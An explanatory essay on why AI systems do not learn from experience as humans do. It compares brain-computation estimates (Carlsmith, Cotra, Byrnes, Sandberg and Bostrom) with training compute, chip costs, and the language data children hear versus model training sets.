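# Why human learning from experience is hard to reproduce in computers, and how much computation it would take

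## What the claim says, and the ideas needed to test it

A person who takes a job editing videos is usually much better at it after six months than in the first week. They have seen which cuts the boss kept and which clips viewers liked, and have changed how they work. A language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word, may pick up a user's taste during one conversation, but it starts the next without that knowledge unless someone has saved notes for it to read. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew this contrast in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending what he guessed was over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his show. When he drafted an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for several paragraphs, became good once he had rewritten enough of them, and were bad again in the next session.

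People often explain this gap by saying that a computer would need enormous computing power and a very long time to learn as humans do. Whether that is right depends on what "as humans do" means. People need few examples. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, an example Patel uses in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, though the teenager has already spent about sixteen years seeing and moving about. People also keep what they learn, or lose it gradually. And old knowledge speeds up new learning, which researchers call positive transfer. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better because of it.

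A learner also has to choose what to try. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what the toy could do. Nobody has to tell the toddler which of these to do when. Improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier skills is usually called continual learning, and most research on it in machines has concentrated on how to keep the earlier skills.

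### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, the weights start out random and training gradually adjusts them until the network does something useful. At each step, the training program presents some examples, measures how wrong the network's answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

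Suppose a toy network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. The right answer is always three times the input, and *w* starts at 0. Given the input 1, the network outputs 0 and is off by 3. A standard rule changes *w* by a small fraction of the error times the input. If that fraction is one tenth and the input is always 1, *w* goes to 0.3, then 0.57, then 0.813. After *n* examples, *w* is 3 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so the network needs 44 examples to get within one percent of the right value, while a person would have guessed the rule after two or three.

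Large networks are trained in small steps because each of their billions of weights affects the answers to many different questions. A correction big enough to settle one example can spoil the answers to others, but small steps over many varied examples let training reach values that suit most of them. With one weight and clean data, a single step could correct the whole error. Sharing weights across questions also causes catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of an old skill when a network trains on a new one.

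Developers do most of this work before anyone uses the model. They start with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and then train it further by rewarding good behaviour. After that, they usually freeze the weights and release the model, so a user who tells it that it did well doesn't change its weights. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that the real learning now happens among the engineers who gather the data, choose the training recipe and build the next version. Their conclusion is fair for frozen weights but too strong for the whole system, because a machine can also store what it learns outside its weights.

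### Where a machine can keep what it learns

Information in the model's current input can also change what it does. A model shown three examples of an unfamiliar notation will often handle the fourth correctly. This is called in-context learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts that researchers demonstrated it across a broad range of tasks in 2020, using models whose weights stayed fixed. A third option is for the harness, the software that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use, to save notes or records of past work and put the relevant ones into the input later. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) similarly sorts existing methods into those that change context, weights or memory, though its memory category mostly covers compressed internal records rather than plain text.

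In-context learning is quick, but it takes a lot of memory. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel uses the example of Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. While it reads, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token. Dividing the size of its weights by the 15 trillion tokens of its training text gives 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. These figures measure storage, not how much the model learned by either route. Still, they show a problem with the popular idea that a company could skip weight updates and fit an employee's whole six months into the input. At Llama's rate, a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space of the weights. Newer designs compress this memory a good deal, and Patel doubts that architecture is the main obstacle.

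Notes take little computation and they last, but they hold only what someone managed to put into words. Patel asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away, and handing written advice to the next beginner. Transformer compares relying on notes to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Notes also cause problems as they accumulate. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists irrelevant retrievals, polluted records and old lessons that do harm once the tasks have changed, and says that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. It proposes managing memory better, without constantly changing the weights.

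Researchers disagree about whether all of this should be called "learning". Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* counts any use of experience to update the weights, the saved state of the harness, or both. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) excludes a frozen model with a temporary context, since nothing persists, but accepts that outside notes can carry lessons from one attempt to the next. The wider definition seems better for comparing machines with people, because an employee who relies on a good notebook has still learned the job if the work keeps improving. But where a lesson is stored greatly affects how much computation is needed, because moving it into the weights normally takes far more examples than using it in context.

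### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a computer as one teaches a child is about as old as computers. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, asked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) what it would take for a machine to play the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell from written answers whether a machine or a person is replying. He cited estimates of the brain's storage from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits and leaned towards the low end. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹, which is about 125 megabytes. Machines at the time could practicably store 10⁷ binary digits. He thought they were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

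The remaining task was the programming. Turing estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and that some sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". At that rate, 60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits gives about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, which is roughly the storage he had allowed. The fifty years is the time people would need to write out an adult mind by hand, not the time a machine would need to learn, and Turing mentioned it to explain why a faster method would be desirable.

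Turing's faster method was the child machine. Programmers would write something like a child's mind, which he hoped had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educate it. As a first approximation, he assumed this would take about as much work as educating a human child. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster. He also noted that if a pupil is taught only by reward and punishment, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child taught a poem this way would have to guess the text and be punished for every wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted another way to give the machine instructions,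 such as a language.

Some of Turing's estimates now look too low for the approach that engineers took. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up about 1.1 × 10¹² bits, a thousand times the storage he allowed for, and such models are trained on far more text than any schoolchild reads. A much smaller program might still play his game well. But his argument was more careful than the modern claim. He estimated storage, speed, programming labour and schooling separately, and he thought that the machinery would be adequate and that the hard part was knowing what to program.

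### Computation, experience and time

The modern claim's phrase "enormous computing power and a long time" mixes up three quantities: computation, experience and elapsed time. Researchers count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on two numbers. Experience is the number of examples, hours of practice or tokens of text the learner gets through, and elapsed time is measured by the calendar. A sample-efficient learner reaches a given skill with little experience and a compute-efficient learner reaches it with little computation, but a learner can easily be one without the other.

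Suppose a depot rejects parcels according to one hidden rule out of 1,048,576 possible rules. Program A lists all the rules, checks each remaining one against every new parcel and crosses out those that fail. If each parcel eliminates half of the remaining rules, A finds the right one after 20 parcels and about 2.1 million checks. Program B adjusts each of its 20 weights once per parcel and needs 5,000 parcels, or 100,000 adjustments. A therefore learns from 250 times fewer parcels than B but, if a check and an adjustment count as equal, uses about 21 times more computation. If one parcel arrives each minute, A finishes in 20 minutes and B in about three and a half days. If B is connected to a thousand depots that share the same rule, it finishes in five minutes, but it still needs 5,000 parcels.

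In real training, too, more computation can make up for less data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. Repeating the text and enlarging the model at first improved predictions on new text, then made them worse. So they penalised large weights up to thirty times more strongly than usual, trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well. That figure is an extrapolation to unlimited model size and number of models, so no real amount of computation would achieve the full gain. Much of the extra computation is needed only during training, though, since a single model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83 percent of the gain from grouping. Developers have had little reason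 to work this way while text was plentiful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) argues that the best use of computation depends on which resource is scarce, and describes a contest called slowrun that fixes the text at 100 million tokens and leaves computation essentially unlimited.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the distinction in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He estimated the computation of a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If a method matched the best human learners in both sample efficiency and computation, training runs of that size would produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once. He therefore reasoned that machines must either learn less from each example or use more computation on it than a brain does. The argument depends on a very rough guess about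 the brain, and it would be much weaker if that guess were a thousand times too low.

A million hours of practice need not take a million hours, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. This works for coding exercises, which a computer can reset and repeat, but works badly for building a business or winning a court case. Patel points out that the results of such work may take months or years to arrive, and that nobody can replay the events with one decision changed. He also argues that inefficient learning matters less than it might seem, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so a model that learns wastefully can still be profitable.

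The obstacle could also be that nobody yet knows the right method, rather than a shortage of any quantity. Dupoux and colleagues take roughly this view. They argue that current systems lack a working combination of learning by watching and learning by acting, with an internal controller to switch between them, and that effective ways to build this at scale do not exist yet. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks instead that continued scaling will give something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". *What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves both possibilities open: a combination of notes, retrieval and periodic training might be enough, or researchers may have to remove the hard boundary between what a model learns in context and what it holds in its weights.

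In principle, the two views predict different things. If only quantity is lacking, the gap should keep narrowing as developers scale up existing methods. If a method is missing, progress should stall until someone changes the algorithm. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a better method reduces the quantity needed, as it did for Kim and colleagues. Computation might also help find the missing method. Dupoux and colleagues propose an outer process, modelled on evolution, that would set the starting state and controller of a learner trained inside it. This process would play much the same role as Turing's human experimenter, and it could require simulating a great many childhoods.

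## Estimates of computation drawn from the brain

Estimating how much computation it would take to simulate a childhood requires a figure for the brain's speed. This speed can't be measured directly, because a brain has no clock and no obvious unit of arithmetic to count. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, did the work for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task that a human brain can do, given the right software.

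Finding an amount of computation that would be enough is easier than finding the smallest such amount. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares himself to someone who wants to build a bridge and wonders whether they have enough bricks. By studying the only existing bridge, they might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but they wouldn't learn how few a more efficient design could use. For similar reasons, he avoids calling any number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain.

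### Counting the signals between neurons

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike runs along the neuron's output fibre to its junctions with other neurons, the synapses, and at each one it can make the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith put most weight on a method that counts these events. He reasoned that whatever happens inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right may leave out most of the chemistry. The basic sum is:

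FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. One FLOP is enough to add a signal's strength to a running total in the receiving neuron, but he allowed up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. Multiplying the lowest values gives 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the highest gives 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike about every three seconds and 10 FLOP per signal, which give about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

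Carlsmith separately estimated the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires. He allowed between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

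The synapse count and the firing rate each widen the range of estimates by a factor of ten, the FLOP per signal by a hundred, and the computation that determines whether a neuron fires by ten thousand. Better counts of cells and spikes would therefore narrow the range only a little. Most of the uncertainty is about how complicated a calculation each neuron performs, and how often a model would have to repeat it. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

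Neurons could be far more complicated than Carlsmith's range allows. In 2020, the neuroscientist David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to predict when a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron would fire. Carlsmith estimates that running a similar network for every neuron could take around 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁰ per neuron, which is ten thousand times the top of his range. But the experiment shows only that this much computation is enough to imitate a neuron closely. A smaller network might do nearly as well, and the brain may work well despite small errors in individual neurons.

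Other arguments favour a lower figure. Neurons are noisy and many are redundant, so modelling each one separately may be unnecessary. The brain also evolved under limits on its size, its energy supply and the speed of its parts, and evolution could only modify existing designs. Carlsmith finds these arguments stronger than those for a higher figure, though he warns that the experts he happened to interview may have favoured lower figures too.

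The total must also include learning, which mostly happens as synapses change in strength and new ones grow. Carlsmith calls this a significant source of uncertainty, but he suspects that learning needs less computation than ordinary signalling, partly because some of the changes are slow. A synapse that adjusts over minutes doesn't need recalculating at every spike. If he is right, adding learning to a model of the brain would take little extra computation. The brain also has slower and less precise ways of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, but he doubts that they add much.

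### The retina, the energy supply and the wiring

Carlsmith's second method starts from a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already roughly do, and scales up to the whole brain. The part chosen is usually the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue in the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec took its job to be detecting edges and motion, and estimated that this needs 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

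But the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Deep networks that predict the retina's output more accurately would need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at full size, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Together, the two estimates span a factor of a hundred million. The retina also changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does, so it is a particularly poor guide to how much computation learning needs.

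Carlsmith tried the same method on the visual cortex, the region that receives signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed. For his middle case, he assumed that people use one percent of the visual cortex for this task, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain, and that fully matching them would take 100 times the classifier's computation. He described his values for these two assumptions as "very made-up". Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

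The third method estimates an upper limit from the brain's power use. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. The minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could reach about 10²¹ FLOP/s if every FLOP erased eight bits, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with multiplying circuits designed like today's.

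These would be upper bounds if the brain had to erase bits the way an ordinary computer does. It may not have to, because in theory a machine can do a very long calculation while erasing few bits. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because several experts were confident of this and partly because his other methods generally gave lower estimates.

A fourth approach is to estimate the brain's computation from how quickly information moves around it. Chips that can't exchange data fast enough sit idle, so there is some reason to expect communication and computation to grow together. The research project AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimated that the brain takes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Eight top supercomputers had a fairly steady 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second.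 At that ratio, the brain would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, instead compared the brain with a V100, a chip that then cost about $10,000. He judged that the brain's communication was no better than the chip's, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith didn't check either calculation.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The other three methods support his central figure only weakly, because they involve so many free choices that they could have fitted almost any answer between 10¹² and 10²⁰. The main evidence for 10¹⁵ is the count of signals and the guess about how much computation each one requires.

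### Why copying a brain would cost more than matching it

Other estimates are much larger, but many of them are for a different task. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered scanning a particular person's brain and running a copy of it on a computer. They estimated that this would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a copy made of spiking neurons, 10²² for one that also tracks the electrical state of each neuron's branches, and 10²⁵ for one that tracks the chemistry of the brain's metabolism. These estimates are between a thousand and ten billion times Carlsmith's central figure.

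The amount of computation rises so steeply because each level multiplies the number of quantities the computer must track. In a simple spiking model, a neuron can be a single running total. In an electrical model, it is a tree of short segments, each with its own voltage and several kinds of channel for charged particles, and the computer must update them all in steps of a fraction of a millisecond. A metabolic model adds the concentrations of many chemicals in each segment.

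A simulation meant to copy a particular person's brain has to preserve whatever makes that brain behave as it does. Nobody is sure which details those are, so anyone making a cautious copy keeps as many as possible. An engineer who only wants to match the brain's performance can leave out anything the task doesn't depend on, but has to understand what the brain is doing to know what to leave out. Copying uses extra computation in place of that understanding, so a simulation that needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s is weak evidence that learning needs anything like as much.

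### From one second to a lifetime

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At Carlsmith's central speed, a brain gets through

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

between birth and its early thirties. Greenblatt's guess of 3 × 10²³ for a lifetime is in the same region. The sum includes sleep, and it counts each second only once, because a brain learns while it works. Most machines learn first and work afterwards, and the learning dominates. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁰ to classify a picture, a billion times less. A computer fast enough to run a system may be hopelessly slow at training it.

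Current training runs are nevertheless much larger than 10²⁴ FLOP. As of 2 December 2026, the highest estimate from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That estimate was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and equals 940 lifetimes, or close to 30,000 years of activity in one brain. An overview of Epoch's research gives a lower figure for the largest known run, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

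Developers rarely publish these figures, so Epoch estimates many of them from the hardware, from the size of the model and its data, or, when it has little else, from benchmark scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives margins of error of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, depending on how good the evidence is. Even with the widest margin, GPT-6 Astra would have used at least 30 lifetimes' worth of computation. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so another company may well have done a larger training run.

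The uncertainty about the brain is bigger. For GPT-6 Astra's training to equal one lifetime, a brain would have to work at 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about nine times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range. If the brain works at 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and the training run equals only eleven days of it. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around the start of 2031. If the brain works at anything close to Carlsmith's central figure, they passed the computation of a human lifetime years ago, and their machines still don't learn as people do.

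### Cotra's anchors and Byrnes's objection

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his estimates in a 2020 draft report on when AI might become transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She considered several biological quantities, which she called anchors, as guides to how much computation training such a system would take. Her lifetime anchor multiplies 10²⁴ FLOP by about 1,000, on the grounds that human engineering tends to be less efficient than biology. That puts the middle of the estimate near 10²⁷ FLOP.

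For her evolution anchor, she assumes that developers would have to repeat the work of natural selection, which also gave people whatever they know at birth. Suppose that 10²¹ animals with nervous systems are alive at any time, and that most are tiny worms whose neurons perform a total of about 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm. In a billion years, or very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, the animals would perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP. That is about a hundred trillion times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

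Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10 percent of the weight in her forecast and the lifetime anchor 5 percent. She discounted the lifetime anchor mainly because it didn't fit measurements of how much data large neural networks need, and because it implied that transformative AI was so cheap that companies could probably have built it already, since 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019 by her estimate.

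Training runs have since grown almost to 10²⁷ FLOP, the middle of Cotra's lifetime estimate, which allows a rough test of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of employees, including GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same family as GPT-6 Astra. One organisation's tasks are a narrow test, and Cotra's estimate covered a wide range. Still, training with today's methods and a thousand lifetimes of computation doesn't seem to produce a system that can simply take over a person's job, which gives some support to her scepticism.

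Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied that the lifetime anchor could deserve much more weight under certain conditions, which he doesn't fully endorse. Human intelligence would have to depend on a particular learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from deep learning, and people would have to be capable of understanding that algorithm and eventually work it out. Neither of Cotra's reasons would then have much force. The amount of data today's networks need would be no guide to how much a different kind of learner needs, and no company could have trained such a learner years ago because none knew how.

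Byrnes also rejects multiplying by 1,000, because Carlsmith's figure already translates the brain's activity into computer arithmetic. Adding a factor for the inefficiency of human engineering would count the same disadvantage twice. If anything, he expects a well-made program to need less than 10²⁴ FLOP. For example, if the brain uses a ring of 30 neurons to produce a steady rhythm, a simulation has to calculate the state of every neuron and connection, whereas a programmer who knows the ring's purpose can write a sine function in one line.

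Given his assumptions, Byrnes considers it plausible (a chance of more than 25 percent) that training would cost under $10 million. He also thinks large-scale systems could follow less than ten years after the discovery. He compares this with deep learning, which took about seven years to go from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to a language model with over a billion weights. The project might need only one or two full-length training runs, since developers can settle most of the design in smaller experiments.

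Cotra and Byrnes could agree on every number up to 10²⁴ and still disagree, because the main question is whether there is a compact method that someone could find. Byrnes's conclusion depends mostly on his assumption that people can understand the algorithm. If human learning instead relies on a messy collection of special mechanisms that evolution accumulated, developers might have to use an automated search, trying huge numbers of designs and training each one. The total computation would then include every failed training run as well as the successful one, and could move a long way towards the evolution anchor.

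### Memory, and learning many things at once

Carlsmith's estimates rest on a big assumption, that a computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the official speed of Nvidia's H100, which Epoch uses as its yardstick, as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. On paper, one H100 is about twice as fast as Carlsmith's central figure for an entire brain. But the standard version has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, and 10¹⁵ synapses would fill that of 12,500.

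People who simulate brains have run short of memory. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the synapses in his simulation. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step. Fast memory is also the most expensive component of an AI chip and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

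For a leading company, 1,250 chips is a small number. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the firm's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Using 1,250 chips efficiently is harder than getting them. If they hold one simulated brain and run it at the speed of a real one, their arithmetic units are idle more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the developer has to rent all of them for 32 years. To avoid that waste, the developer must run the simulation much faster than real time or have many copies learn at once from the same stored connections.

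Running a model faster depends on how quickly signals can travel between the chips, while learning in parallel depends on the algorithm. Ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old could each spend an hour doing something different, such as reading about trucks or building sandcastles in a virtual world. Byrnes discusses whether the copies could then be merged into one model that has learned all of it. Today's training methods routinely do something similar by averaging the corrections from many examples before changing the weights, but nobody knows whether a brain-like method would allow it. Some lessons also have to come in order, since a pupil needs to learn multiplication before advanced algebra, but it's unclear how much of a thirty-year education has to happen one step at a time.

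If most of the learning can happen in parallel, the elapsed time is short. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days, and at the same rate 10²⁴ would take 140 days. Epoch AI judges that training runs longer than about nine months are poor value, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. A learner that needed thirty years of experience in sequence and in real time would be impractical even if its computation were free.

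### What 10²⁴ FLOP costs now

At its official speed, an H100 needs about 140,000 hours for 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers. Real training runs often achieve around 40 percent of that speed. If a developer keeps the chips that busy, the training takes 351,000 hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74 per chip-hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At the transaction price, the training costs about $960,000. If it needs 16-bit numbers, which halve the chip's speed, and the developer pays the advertised price, it costs about $2.5 million.

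A company with its own chips would pay less. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that in July 2026 an H200 cost a large cloud company that owned it $1.22 an hour. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the 8-bit version of the calculation would cost about $430,000. Prices also tend to fall. Epoch AI finds that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance every year since 2023.

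The table applies the rental prices to different assumptions about the brain. Each row assumes a billion seconds of computation at the given speed. The costs cover only arithmetic, with the chips running at 40 percent of their official speed, and leave out staff, data and failed attempts.

| Assumed speed of the brain | Where the figure comes from | Computation in a lifetime | Lifetimes in GPT-6 Astra's training | Rental cost of one lifetime |
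|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | Bottom of Carlsmith's preferred range | 10²² FLOP | 94,000 | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Carlsmith's central figure | 10²⁴ FLOP | 940 | $1 million to $2.5 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Top of Carlsmith's preferred range | 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.4 | $100 million to $250 million |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.94 | $1 billion to $2.5 billion |
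| 10²¹ FLOP/s | A deep network for every neuron | 10³⁰ FLOP | about 1/1,000 | $1 trillion to $2.5 trillion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP/s | Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10³⁴ FLOP | about 1/10,000,000 | over $10 quadrillion |

Learning a job takes much less than a lifetime if the learner already has an adult's knowledge. At the central figure, the six months a new video editor takes to become good at the work amount to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, including nights and weekends. Renting that much computation would cost between $15,000 and $39,000, about what many employers would pay the editor. At the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, it would cost a hundred times as much. That would be far too much to spend on training one editor, but a software company could afford it if every copy of its model then had the skill.

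## How much experience people and language models consume

GPT-6 Astra's training used as much computation as 940 human lifetimes, by Carlsmith's central figure. The difference in experience is much larger, at least for language.

### Counting the words

Researchers estimate how much language a child hears by recording families, counting the words adults say and scaling up. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, pooled transcripts from 42 children and calculated an average of 1,537 words an hour. With 12 hours of exposure a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by the age of three. Frank found no clear change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36 months. If the rate stayed the same until age 18, the total would be 121 million words, though this extrapolates far beyond the ages studied and leaves out what older children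 read.

Other estimates are within a factor of about three. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, while *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses 30,000. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) estimates a total of about 350 million words by college age. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) gives a much lower figure from 1997 of 3,500 words a day, which seems to cover little more than reading.

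Most leading AI companies keep the size of their training text secret, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. The table converts words to tokens at 1.3 tokens per word, the rate used in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

| Estimate of a person's input | Words by 18 | Tokens by 18 | Childhoods in V4-Pro's text |
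|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 words a day | 23 million | 30 million | 1,100,000 |
| 13,000 words a day | 85 million | 111 million | 300,000 |
| 1,537 words an hour, 12 hours a day | 121 million | 158 million | 210,000 |
| 30,000 words a day | 197 million | 256 million | 130,000 |
| 350 million words by college age | 350 million | 455 million | 73,000 |

Patel, in his essay on data for the Dwarkesh Podcast, assumes 2,000 words an hour and arrives at about 200 million by adulthood. That is a reasonable working figure. It equals 260 million tokens, so the ratio is

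33 × 10¹² ÷ 2.6 × 10⁸ ≈ 127,000

At the same pace, one person would need 2.3 million years to get through V4-Pro's text. Reading a lot makes little difference. Someone who read for two hours a day from age 8, at 250 words a minute, would add about 110 million words by 18, which would lower the ratio to 82,000.

The amount of text a model trains on is also somewhat hard to measure. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for a training set that would come to more than 15 trillion under other developers' schemes. Programs also generate some of the text, partly by rewriting existing material. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully open family from a university in Abu Dhabi, trained on 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion were generated this way. Without those, the total is still equivalent to 46,000 childhoods.

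### What the senses add

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a child's optic nerves carry 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes in the first four years, based on 2 million fibres each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours. A language model's training set of 10¹³ tokens, at 2 bytes each, contains 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On this count, a four-year-old has seen over fifty times as much data as the model has read.

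A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which argues that most of the gap between people and machines disappears when examined closely, corrects LeCun's figures. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that an optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of his rate. The two eyes see much the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps a fifth to the information from the first. Training sets have grown to as much as 4 × 10¹³ tokens, each with about 4 bits of information. On these figures, a child's eyes have delivered 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, still 15 times the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in the text.

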